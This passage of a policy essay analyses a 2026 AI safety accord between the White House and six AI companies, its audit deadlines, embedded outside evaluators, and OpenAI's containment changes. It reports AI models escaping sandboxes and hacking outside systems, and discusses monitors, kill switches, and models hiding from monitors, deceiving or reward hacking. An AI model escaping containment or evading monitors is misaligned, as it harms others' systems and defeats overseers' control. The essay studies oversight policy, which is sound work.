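3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

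The first layer goes beyond the June executive order because it applies during training. It clearly covers an agent that escapes from a test of an unfinished model.

The fourth layer would give staff with safety warnings a route to directors who do not run the company. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The route would help only if the directors understand the warning and are willing to delay a profitable product.

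In the third layer, an auditor checks whether controls are working, and so could approve a weak control that works as its designers intended. To find out whether the control is strong enough, the auditor would have to attack it or compare it with a standard. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but in September they had no shared standards.

According to Mascellino's account of the text, the auditor reports to the board committee. Mascellino mentions no duty to publish the findings or send them to the government, so the public could learn that an audit took place without learning its result.

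### The first deadlines

The accord set no dates. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the group adopted its charter later that month.

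Officials from the group met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026) lists five commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
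| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The escapes evidently influenced the timetable. The White House statement says the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

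Each company must hire its auditor by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline to finish. An auditor who starts on the last day will have a month before the board committee is due to meet, and the minimum standards may not exist until the end of that month. In an earlier trial at Anthropic, one evaluator needed three weeks to examine only some of the systems that monitor the company's agents. In January, the committees can therefore confirm that each company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, but they will probably have little evidence of how well the controls work.

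The companies also kept releasing models after the signing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 before the first deadline.

### Promises without penalties

Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord creates no new legal duties and that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. No regulator enforces the accord. Clayton's group can call the companies to a meeting, but the companies set their own internal standards and hire their own auditors, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to keep a client. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

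Its coverage is also incomplete. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

A bill to require safety reviews failed to pass the Senate on the day of the signing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026). His objection prevented quick passage but does not show how a full vote would have gone. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that separate talks between the parties had already stalled. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections on November 3.

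Defenders of the accord can say that it produced commitments at once, while a law might have taken months or years. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord also leaves open the option of making its measures law later, when the companies and their auditors have learned which ones work.

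The argument about speed is a good one for having some controls while Congress deliberates, since the industry moves fast. It is a weaker argument against legislation, because the president's own party had just blocked the faster route to a law. Zuckerberg's argument depends on what the companies disclose, because people outside a company have little reason to trust an audit if they cannot see who did it, what it covered or what the auditor found.

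The promises have some legal support. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's rules. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must have independent evaluators test their models. A false public statement about an audit could also violate consumer protection law, or securities law if investors relied on it. These rules may eventually do more than the accord to make companies hire good auditors, but none of them lets Clayton's group punish a company for breaking the accord.

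Some companies want more than a voluntary scheme. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary steps. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, combined with the companies' own tests and independent assessment.

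Microsoft's proposal would give government testing a legal basis that CAISI's agreements lack. It would also place the heaviest burden on the companies that lead the field, which may not include Microsoft. A compulsory test before release would come too late to prevent a model from escaping during training, so the independent assessment would have to cover training as well.

### What an embedded assessor would see

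The accord does not specify how much the outside auditor may see. An auditor could write a report after only reading the company's policies and interviewing a few managers. Charnock and colleagues propose a much closer examination through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work in the company's offices with access similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

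The evaluators could use the company's monitoring systems, sandboxes, training environments and unreleased models. They could interview staff, join meetings and follow internal message channels. They could also read agents' logs, incident reports and the results of the company's own tests. Their access would match that of employees who assess the same risks, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request.

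Evaluators have tried this twice. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack some of the systems that monitor the company's agents. The evaluator found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

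The visit to OpenAI also showed how narrow "embedded" access can be. The investigators could not send requests to the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Six days were enough to study how the agents had behaved, but not to judge OpenAI's controls as a whole.

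A company and its evaluators have to settle seven questions before an assessment begins. The last column lists the answers Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Question | Main options | Recommended answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents, limits on agents, the models' alignment | All three at first, other areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three |
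| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | By invitation, at regular intervals, after an event, unannounced | Continuous presence, with a special investigation after a serious incident or major change |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Terms agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
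| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a similar body, the government | A senior employee, then the board; eventually the government if nobody else acts |

The company could remove sensitive details from a report but could not delete a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would tell readers if a deletion affected the conclusions. The company would then publish its own response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepted. These rules are much stronger than anything in the accord, under which the auditor's report goes to the board.

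### The three areas to start with

The first area is the monitoring of agents inside the company. Evaluators would check whether the monitors cover all the important activity and reliably detect harmful behaviour, and how staff respond to alerts.

The second is security controls and permissions, which set what an agent is allowed to access. Evaluators would test whether an agent could get past them.

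The third is alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Evaluators would look for deception and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without properly doing the task. They would test the model at every stage of development and assess whether the company's methods will still work on more capable models.

An unnoticed escape requires a failure in each of these areas. In the earlier example, a model tried to get around its restrictions 100 times a day. If the sandbox stops 99 of those attempts, one gets through each day. If the monitor catches nine in ten of those escapes, the company has an unnoticed escape about once every ten days. Making the monitor ten times less likely to miss an escape would reduce that to one every 100 days.

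The calculation assumes that the sandbox and the monitor fail independently. But a model skilled enough to break out of the sandbox may also be better at hiding from the monitor, which would make unnoticed escapes more frequent than calculated. Outside evaluators have a chance of finding such a connection only if they can examine the sandbox, the monitor and the model together.

### Costs and weaknesses of embedded assessment

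Companies have reasons to hesitate about letting evaluators into their offices. Evaluators may see trade secrets unrelated to the assessment, and their report could expose the company to lawsuits or bad publicity. The work also takes staff away from other tasks. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work, restricting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before joining a competitor. Standard contracts and a staff member assigned to help the evaluators would save time.

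Working on site has security advantages as well. A company can let evaluators use its most sensitive systems without sending copies elsewhere.

Independence is harder to protect, because evaluators who work alongside a company's employees for years may begin to share the employees' assumptions and may avoid criticism that could lose them their access. Publishing detailed reports would let outsiders notice if the evaluators became too lenient. Requiring the company to change evaluators every few years would also help, although each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

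The evidence for embedded assessment is promising but limited, since it comes from two short visits. The visit to Anthropic is the stronger evidence because it uncovered weaknesses that the company's own staff had missed. Nobody has yet shown that a permanent team would keep finding important problems.

Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators access like an employee's. Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have expressed general support. These promises go further than the accord and Anthropic's June commitments, which covered early testing by government partners but not outside examination of how the company uses its own models. The auditors that the companies hire by December 31 could be embedded evaluators, but the timetable does not require it.

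### What OpenAI changed in November

OpenAI had already changed its rules before the December meeting. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, says OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

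The company can also order a halt from a central system, which stops a job's model output within 35 seconds. An agent can run many commands in that time. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order, so the system depends on monitors that detect problems early.

Two changes concern who decides how widely OpenAI may use a model. The company now prepares a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers must explain why they think a danger is under control, so it is not enough that evaluators found no danger in ordinary tests.

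OpenAI also requires a review each time it makes a model more widely available, first before the model moves from research to use by staff and again before it goes from staff to the public. A government review before release happens near the second review. The first review covers internal use, when agents may get their first access to the company's real work. OpenAI still decides whether the evidence is good enough, so the value of the new steps depends partly on whether an outside evaluator can read and challenge the safety cases.

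Government pressure probably explains only part of this. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate in the summer, and its September pause began nine days before the accord. The escapes gave the company a strong reason to act, since another one could harm other people's systems and lead to a lawsuit. Florida was already trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Altman had said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

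The accord calls for controls, a team, an auditor and a board committee, but not for safety cases or a review before staff use a model. OpenAI therefore went further on internal use than the White House had asked.

Officials still had some influence. When OpenAI prepared the new rules, it had seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's models off the market in June, had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and was facing questions from the European Commission. Treating the escapes as a private matter would have been risky. The accord then set a public deadline for OpenAI to hire an outsider to check whether its controls work, which OpenAI might not have chosen to do on its own.
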